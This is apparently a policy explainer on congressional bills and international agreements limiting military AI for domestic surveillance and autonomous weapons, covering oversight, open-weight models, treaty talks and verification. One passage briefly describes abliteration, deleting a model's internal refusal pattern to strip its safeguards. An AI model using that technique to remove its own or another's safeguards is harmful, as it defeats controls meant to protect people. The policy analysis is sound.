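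Slotkin's bill would prohibit the search because the office has no individual legal basis for tracking each owner. It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI "solely" to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. An official could avoid this second bar by adding another purpose, such as protecting a nearby base, but would still need a legal basis for tracking each person. Gillibrand's bill would also prohibit the search, because the model has to match phones to names. Her exception for protecting military installations requires a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". The Coons-Reed exception for lawful activities might permit all of this.

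The bills are harder to apply if the office is looking for people who met a suspected foreign agent, because it has an individual reason to track the agent but none to track the other 999,999 owners. It is unclear under Slotkin's text whether examining those owners' records counts as "monitoring" them. Congress could resolve this by requiring a court order, naming the person the search is about, to search any database made up mostly of Americans' records.

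### A drone swarm

Suppose a commander sends 200 armed drones to destroy any armoured vehicle they find in a ten-kilometre square, and nobody approves the individual attacks. Under the directive, the Pentagon could field this swarm after the usual reviews, or with a waiver. The commander judged the situation before deciding to launch, and on Sayler's reading the directive may require no further human judgment.

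Slotkin's bill adds the word "supervision", so a swarm that loses contact with its operators would probably break the rule unless Hegseth had signed a waiver. To sign one, he would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the drones err no more often than trained people doing the same job. The second condition is much easier to test than "appropriate" judgment. If people make a mistake in 1% of attacks, the Pentagon would need 299 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the drones do no worse. At a human error rate of 0.1%, it would need nearly 3,000. The safeguard is weak because Hegseth certifies the result himself, can renew the waiver every year, and tells Congress only afterwards.

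Gillibrand's bill would ban the swarm, because the bill's exceptions for autonomous weapons mainly cover defence against incoming attacks and non-lethal systems. But it allows semi-autonomous weapons that attack "specific target groups" an operator has selected. A column of tanks that an operator has seen on video is clearly such a group, but Pentagon lawyers might argue that all the armoured vehicles in the square are one too. The bill could close this gap by requiring the operator to identify the actual vehicles rather than just describe a type.

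Under the Coons-Reed bill, the secretary could exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors from the bill's policy and oversight requirements by finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless one of the four congressional defence committees objected within 30 days. The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment would still apply, but the bill barely defines what judgment is appropriate. The committees' power to object may not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress cannot overrule the executive on its own because Congress must pass a law to do so, and a single committee has a weaker claim than a whole house. If a court struck out the power to object but kept the rest of the exception, the secretary could exempt such weapons without the committees' agreement.

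A language model might select the targets while drones only fly where it sends them. Most definitions cover a weapon that can "select and engage" targets, so lawyers could argue that neither the model nor the drone counts. Another bill before the U.S. Congress covers systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. Because it says "or" instead of "and", splitting the work between two programs would not exempt a weapon system.

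### A contractor with a downloaded model

In the last case, a contractor downloads an open-weight model and does either job for the Pentagon. No lab has a contract to enforce, a filter to run or any way to learn of the work. A rule on the user would apply whichever model the contractor chose, because all three bills cover artificial intelligence in general rather than particular vendors.

Contractors are harder to cover. Courts treat a private company that searches on the government's instructions as the government's agent, so the Fourth Amendment would still apply. The bills might not, because each restricts what the Department may do. A company could build a million profiles on its own initiative, with its own computers, and then sell them. The Department could say that it had used no AI and had only bought a report. A binding statute would forbid the Department to request, pay for or use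 the results of anything it may not do itself, as the executive order already does for intelligence agencies. This argument is weaker for weapons, because the military would normally still be the one using force.

Procurement rules could apply the same limits to contractors, though Hegseth's January order uses them for the opposite purpose. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to speed up adoption of advanced models "from multiple vendors", which makes any one lab easier to replace. Neither measure would override a statute. The defence bill for fiscal 2026 already directs the Pentagon to write security standards for AI into its contracting rules, including for companies that only host or store the systems. Congress could add a clause requiring contractors to keep logs and show them to auditors.

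Gillibrand's bill contains a reporting clause for companies that supply frontier models, and the Pentagon would have to add it to existing contracts within 90 days. A company would have to report the theft of a model to the Pentagon within 72 hours and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. The clause would not require companies to report forbidden uses by the customer.

### Who would inspect, and who could sue

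Any of these limits could fail if nobody outside the programme can see what the model is doing. The fiscal 2026 bill requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems but gives it until January 2028. The bill defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, which would exclude a surveillance programme used by 40 analysts. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer than 500 users.

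The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified files and subpoena contractors. But the defence secretary may block an inquiry into intelligence or operational matters on national security grounds, as long as Congress is told. In January 2025 Trump fired the inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. The Senate committee's bill would have the Pentagon's testing office check autonomous weapons. According to Liang, the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

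Auditors at the Government Accountability Office would be more independent because they work for Congress, though they have often struggled to get access to intelligence programmes. The audit wouldn't have to be large. If one prompt in 10,000 is for a forbidden use, an auditor who reads 30,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such prompt. At five minutes per prompt, the reading would take one person 2,500 hours, or a little more than a year. Bulk surveillance should be easier to find, since a system that profiles a million people leaves at least a million entries. All of this assumes that the logs are complete and that the programme's managers can't edit them. Gillibrand's bill would require logs good enough for an investigation, and the Senate committee's bill would require records of how weapons select targets.

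Lawsuits are a poor substitute for inspection. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not prove that the government was monitoring them. People whose phones are in a secret database will usually have the same problem. A statute could send disputes to a court that already handles classified cases and have a lawyer with a security clearance argue for the public.

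It could also let suppliers and their employees bring suspected violations to that court, and forbid the Pentagon from excluding a company for refusing an illegal use. Otherwise, the Pentagon might exclude a supplier that invoked the law, as it excluded Anthropic. A company that wrongly believed a use was illegal would also need some protection, or no company would risk refusing.

To penalize violations, Congress could forbid the Pentagon to spend any money on the banned use. Officials who knowingly violate such a spending ban risk dismissal and, under the Antideficiency Act, up to two years in prison. Prosecutors have apparently never brought a case under that law, so deterrence would have to come mainly from the threat to officials' careers.

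### Speed and flexibility

The military's best objection to requiring human approval is that there may not be time for it. A missile that travels one kilometre a second and appears on radar 20 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If 40 arrive together, an operator has half a second to approve each interception. No sensible rule would require that, and none of the three bills clearly does. Gillibrand's bill and the Coons-Reed bill make exceptions for defence against such attacks, and the standard in Slotkin's bill is loose enough to allow interceptions without individual approval.

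Attack is a harder case. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, which makes a drone that needs permission to strike useless. Gillibrand's bill permits the operator to choose the target before launch, but the military would then be unable to strike targets that appear later. An enemy that accepts more mistakes would not have this disadvantage. Hegseth went further in his January memorandum, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

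Reviews take time and some weapons will fail them, so Coons and Reed are too optimistic when they reply that oversight "is not a brake on adoption" and makes confident adoption possible. A better reply is that Congress can keep the delay small. Under the Coons and Reed bill, an approval lasts three years and covers similar versions of the weapon. Testing a weapon properly can also be quicker than withdrawing it after it has attacked the wrong people.

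A statute may also become outdated faster than Congress can amend it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years unless Congress renews them. Expiration suits rules on weapons, whose reliability may improve, but it would be a mistake for surveillance rules, because a deadlocked Congress could let the protection lapse. For urgent cases, Congress could allow a 60-day weapons waiver that ends unless both houses pass a law extending it. The secretary could then act at once but could not keep renewing the waiver alone.

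Speed is a much weaker argument in the case of domestic surveillance. An emergency usually involves particular suspects, and FISA already lets the government begin intercepting communications in an emergency and seek the court's approval within days. A new statute could use the same procedure. The Pentagon's spokesman says the department has "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a ban on both would require little of the department beyond record-keeping.

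### The defence bill and the next Congress

The annual defence authorization bill is the most likely route into law because Congress passes one every year. Slotkin expected the Senate committee to include her text in its first draft, and told NOTUS in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* that this would mean both parties had agreed to it. The committee instead largely used the Coons-Reed text, which the Republican majority accepted. Liang describes that text as less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The committee's version is stronger on weapons than the directive. It requires that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and it sets up a register of failures and near misses. The House committee mostly told the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year.

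The full Senate never passed its version. A July 14 vote to begin debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its bill on July 22. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that replaces both bills. The Senate committee's limits will bind the Pentagon only if the negotiators kept them and the bill becomes law.

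Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats, whose senators wrote all these proposals, will then control both houses and decide which ones get a vote. They will still need Republican support to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two thirds of each house to override his veto. Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill in January 2021, but that bill's main purpose was to fund and run the military, and few members would have risked losing it over a dispute about AI.

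The next defence bill will probably not become law until late 2027. It will most likely build on the directive's standard and add more testing and reporting, because Republicans have already accepted similar wording. A surveillance limit as specific as Gillibrand's is less likely, though it would do more to stop what Anthropic's contract tried to prevent. Inspection could start much sooner, because from January Democratic committee chairs can demand the contracts, the waivers and Claude Gov's risk scores, and issue subpoenas if the Pentagon refuses. They can do this without 60 votes or the president's signature, though the administration can resist in court.

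## Rules that reach foreign suppliers and freely downloadable models

Even a statute that covered every model the Pentagon could use would bind only the American government. Other states have their own suppliers, and the statute couldn't make those companies set limits. No vendor can withhold an open-weight model, so a foreign army or police force can use one without asking anybody.

### Open models in armies and police work

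Militaries were interested in open models before the dispute with Anthropic. Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) that a team including members of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had built an assistant called ChatBIT. The team took a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogue records. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters described army tenders that named the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that ran on DeepSeek's technology. Research papers, tenders and product launches are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it uses in the field.

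OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes the clearest surveillance case. Users who were probably in China had asked ChatGPT to help with code and sales material for a tool that searched Western social media for talk of protests against the Chinese government. They claimed that the tool's reports went to Chinese security services. OpenAI closed their accounts, but the tool apparently ran on a version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, so Meta had no account to close.

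The American military also uses open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron. As of late 2026, the best open models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. As Patel argued, that gap matters little for surveillance.

A government can forbid companies in its territory to publish new models, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 takes up about 4.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, so it fits on a memory stick. American law also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes in China. The Biden administration's January 2025 export controls on model weights exempted weights that were already public, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

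### Why a licence is a weak limit

A developer can publish a model under a licence that forbids military use, as Meta did with Llama. Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Days later it gave American national security agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama, so the ban no longer applied to every military.

To enforce such a term, Meta would first have to learn of the use, which normally happens on a closed network. It would then need a court with power over the user, and a Chinese court is unlikely to order the Chinese army to delete a model. Even in the United States, a copyright owner whose work the federal government uses without permission can claim money but can't get an order to stop. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights at all, since a training process, not a human author, produces them.

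Many developers don't try to restrict how their models are used. DeepSeek's original licence for its V3 model barred military use "in any way". A month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the work for any purpose. A developer that wants its model to spread has a commercial reason to drop restrictions, because business customers dislike having to interpret them.

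When no vendor can refuse access and the licence isn't worth enforcing, the remaining option is to regulate the user. Only its own law or an international agreement can bind a foreign government.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. One protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them much. The convention's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

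The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. Most of them wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and about a dozen wanted it within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday the majority had given up the promise of a protocol and was offering only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

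A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting this instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. The ICRC's assessment is more accurate, because the experts had already been meeting for years, and Russia and the United States, which both weakened the text, can still veto whatever the group produces.

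States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such a treaty can still affect countries that don't join. The landmine treaty, for example, forbids its members to help anyone do what it bans. A similar clause on autonomous weapons could stop a French or Canadian lab from supplying such a weapon to the Pentagon, much as European export controls kept execution drugs from American prisons. But the Pentagon buys its frontier models from American companies, so it would lose little.

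### Votes, exemptions and declarations

The UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, which summarises the version passed in committee, the resolution calls on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A year later, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These votes are not binding, and support that was already nearly universal had no visible effect on the CCW talks in Geneva.

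The American position has hardened since 2024, when the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The 2025 resolution only set up a three-day exchange of views, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation feared an "unhelpful path" towards global governance.

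The European Union's AI Act has much more force, and it applies to foreign companies that sell an AI system in the EU or whose system's output people use there. Among other things, it bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own. For a large company, fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Publishing a system under an open licence doesn't exempt it from the bans.

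But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member governments. A French intelligence service can therefore run surveillance software only for national security without following the Act, even though a French police force that buys the same software has to follow it.

The Council of Europe, a separate body of 46 countries that oversees human rights treaties, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided those activities respect international law. Governments that join must report to the other parties on what they have done, but the convention provides no inspectors. The United States signed in September 2024, but signing alone does not bind it.

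The newest declaration, the Paris Call of November 9, 2026, covers neither of the two uses that Anthropic refused. It concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead reports six countries and ten companies, and names the United States, China, Google and Meta as the main absentees.

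It does mention open models. Developers "acknowledge" the risk of people removing a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique that finds and deletes the pattern inside a model associated with refusing requests. They promise no specific action on that risk, though they do promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which excludes any copy that somebody else has downloaded.

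### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries, so an agreement between them would matter more than most of these texts. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced one on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version is much weaker. He then said that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who sends out 200 drones to choose their own targets has been involved in the launch, so this third version would permit most fully autonomous weapons.

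No published wording settles which version the two leaders meant. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in writing that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

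China's language on human control is also flexible. Its account of an earlier summit in September used the phrase "always under human control", which is also the title of a 2026 paper (Stan, *'Always under human control'*). In the Geneva talks, though, China has defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can switch off once it is running. Almost no army would want such a weapon, so China would give up nothing under a ban on it. At Shenzhen, Xi again called for human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

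More practical work may come from the September summit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on speeding up work on military crisis communications. A hotline can help after an autonomous weapon has attacked something by mistake, but it doesn't limit who may build such weapons.

### Older human rights law on surveillance

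None of these talks would limit mass domestic surveillance by an intelligence agency. The much older International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights comes closest, because it forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. The United States has ratified it, but American courts do not enforce it directly. A UN committee reviews each country's record but can't compel a change. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

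In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to private life, partly because no independent body had authorised it. The court accepted bulk interception in principle if safeguards apply from start to finish. It can also hear cases from people who can't prove that anyone monitored them, whereas the American case of *Clapper* ended for lack of such proof.

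| Instrument | Whom it binds | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW talks | Nobody yet | Draft instrument due by the end of 2028 | Not covered | Undecided |
| General Assembly resolutions | Nobody | Call for an instrument | Not covered | No inspection |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users in the EU market | Exempt if purely military | Limits some police uses, exempts national security | National authorities can fine |
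| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Excludes defence | Allows a national security exemption | States report to one another |
| Paris Call | Nobody by law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Voluntary publication |
| Shenzhen understanding | Two governments, politically | Perhaps "major" actions only | Not covered | Nothing announced |
| European Convention on Human Rights | 46 European states | No specific rule | Bulk interception only with safeguards | Individuals can sue |

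### What an inspector could see

Even if the experts in Geneva produced a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, it could be hard to verify. Inspectors can count silos under a nuclear missile treaty and take samples under a chemical weapons treaty, but a drone that waits for permission to strike may look exactly like one that doesn't. The first kind sends a picture to an operator and waits for a "yes". A programmer could convert it into the second kind by adding a few lines of code that supply the "yes" after two seconds if nobody answers.

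Inspecting a drone's software wouldn't prove compliance, because the operator could load a different version the next day. Few armies would let a foreign inspector read it anyway, since knowing how a drone recognises a tank would help an enemy disguise one. If a language model in a data centre picks the targets, the drone itself may contain nothing unusual.

One proposed answer is to check the decision instead of the machine. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and the order to fire. The army would send inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each record while keeping the record itself secret. If somebody later disputed an attack, the army would have to produce the record that matched the fingerprint, and it couldn't write a matching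 one afterwards. The timing of approvals would also be informative, since an officer who approved 600 targets in a ten-hour shift could have spent an average of at most one minute on each.

An army could still leave an attack out of the records, so inspectors would need another way to learn that it happened. That is feasible for a strike on a city, where there are witnesses and wreckage, but much harder for a strike on a trench. The records would also show only that a person pressed a button, which a careless person can do as fast as the prompts appear.

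Limits on types of target avoid some of this. The ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objects by nature. A drone that hunts radars, like the Harpy, could remain legal. Investigators can often establish that a drone killed a person on foot, but they still have to find out whether an operator chose that person, so this rule needs the records as well. It has the advantage of ruling out some designs from the start. An army that may only use autonomy against radars has no lawful reason to train or test software that attacks people by itself, and investigators can find evidence of such work at test ranges, in training data and from defectors.

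Controls on hardware are the most developed of the three, though they were designed for other purposes. The United States restricts the AI chips that China can buy, and in mid-November it tightened those rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. These restrictions make it harder to train a frontier model, but they do little to stop a drone from recognising vehicles with a cheap processor, or an office from running a 4.5-gigabyte model on ordinary computers. A treaty could instead require each weapon to have a physical lock that releases it only after receiving a coded signal, as some nuclear weapons do. Inspectors could examine the lock, but fitting one to every cheap drone would be expensive, and a jammed drone could not receive the code.

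A treaty can be useful without any of this. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army is known to have used such lasers systematically. But armies gave up little, because they had other ways to disable soldiers. They expect much more from autonomous weapons, so they would be more tempted to break a treaty limiting them.

### The argument from foreign rivals

This temptation is behind a common objection to any limit at home, that America's rivals will ignore it and gain an advantage. Bessent made a related point after Shenzhen, saying that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He thought the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", but a military planner could reasonably disagree.

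In a hypothetical example, an army sends 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them. If each strike needs an operator's approval, only 40 drones can attack. If operators identify targets correctly 95% of the time, those drones hit 38 correct targets and 2 wrong ones. Drones that need no approval can all attack, and if they are right 80% of the time, they hit 80 correct targets and 20 wrong ones. The autonomous drones hit about twice as many correct targets but make ten times as many mistakes, which a commander might accept over open sea but not over a city. At 98% accuracy, they would make no more mistakes than the supervised drones, and Anthropic's objection about reliability would no longer apply.

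States that feel threatened do abandon limits their enemies never accepted. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the landmine treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They had observed the treaty for years even though Russia had never joined, and they left when they began to expect a war in which mines would matter.

But an unreliable weapon can hurt the army that uses it, by hitting its own troops or starting a fight its leaders didn't want. Two automated forces that react to each other could escalate within minutes. Both governments have an interest in preventing that, whoever is ahead, which may be why Bessent could announce an agreement on this subject in a week when Washington was also tightening its chip controls. The rivals' argument is strongest against a permanent ban that only one side observes, and weaker against a requirement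 to test weapons before using them, which takes time but removes weapons that don't work.

It is also weaker against a single lab's refusal than against a law. If OpenAI and xAI will supply what Anthropic won't, the United States gives up very little to China when Anthropic refuses. A critic can't easily claim both that the refusal changes nothing and that it endangers the country.

The argument hardly applies to mass domestic surveillance. China gains no military advantage over the United States by watching its own residents, so the Pentagon would have none to offset by watching Americans. Officials do need to find foreign agents in the United States, but that work starts with suspicion of particular people, and neither Anthropic's limit nor the stricter bills in Congress would prevent officials from investigating them.

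Foreign governments can, however, use open models to analyze Americans' data, and no limit on the Pentagon would stop them. Congress addressed part of this problem in 2024 by forbidding data brokers to sell Americans' sensitive records to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies they control. That law works whichever model the buyer has, because it keeps the buyer from getting the records. The same brokers may still sell many of those records to the Pentagon.
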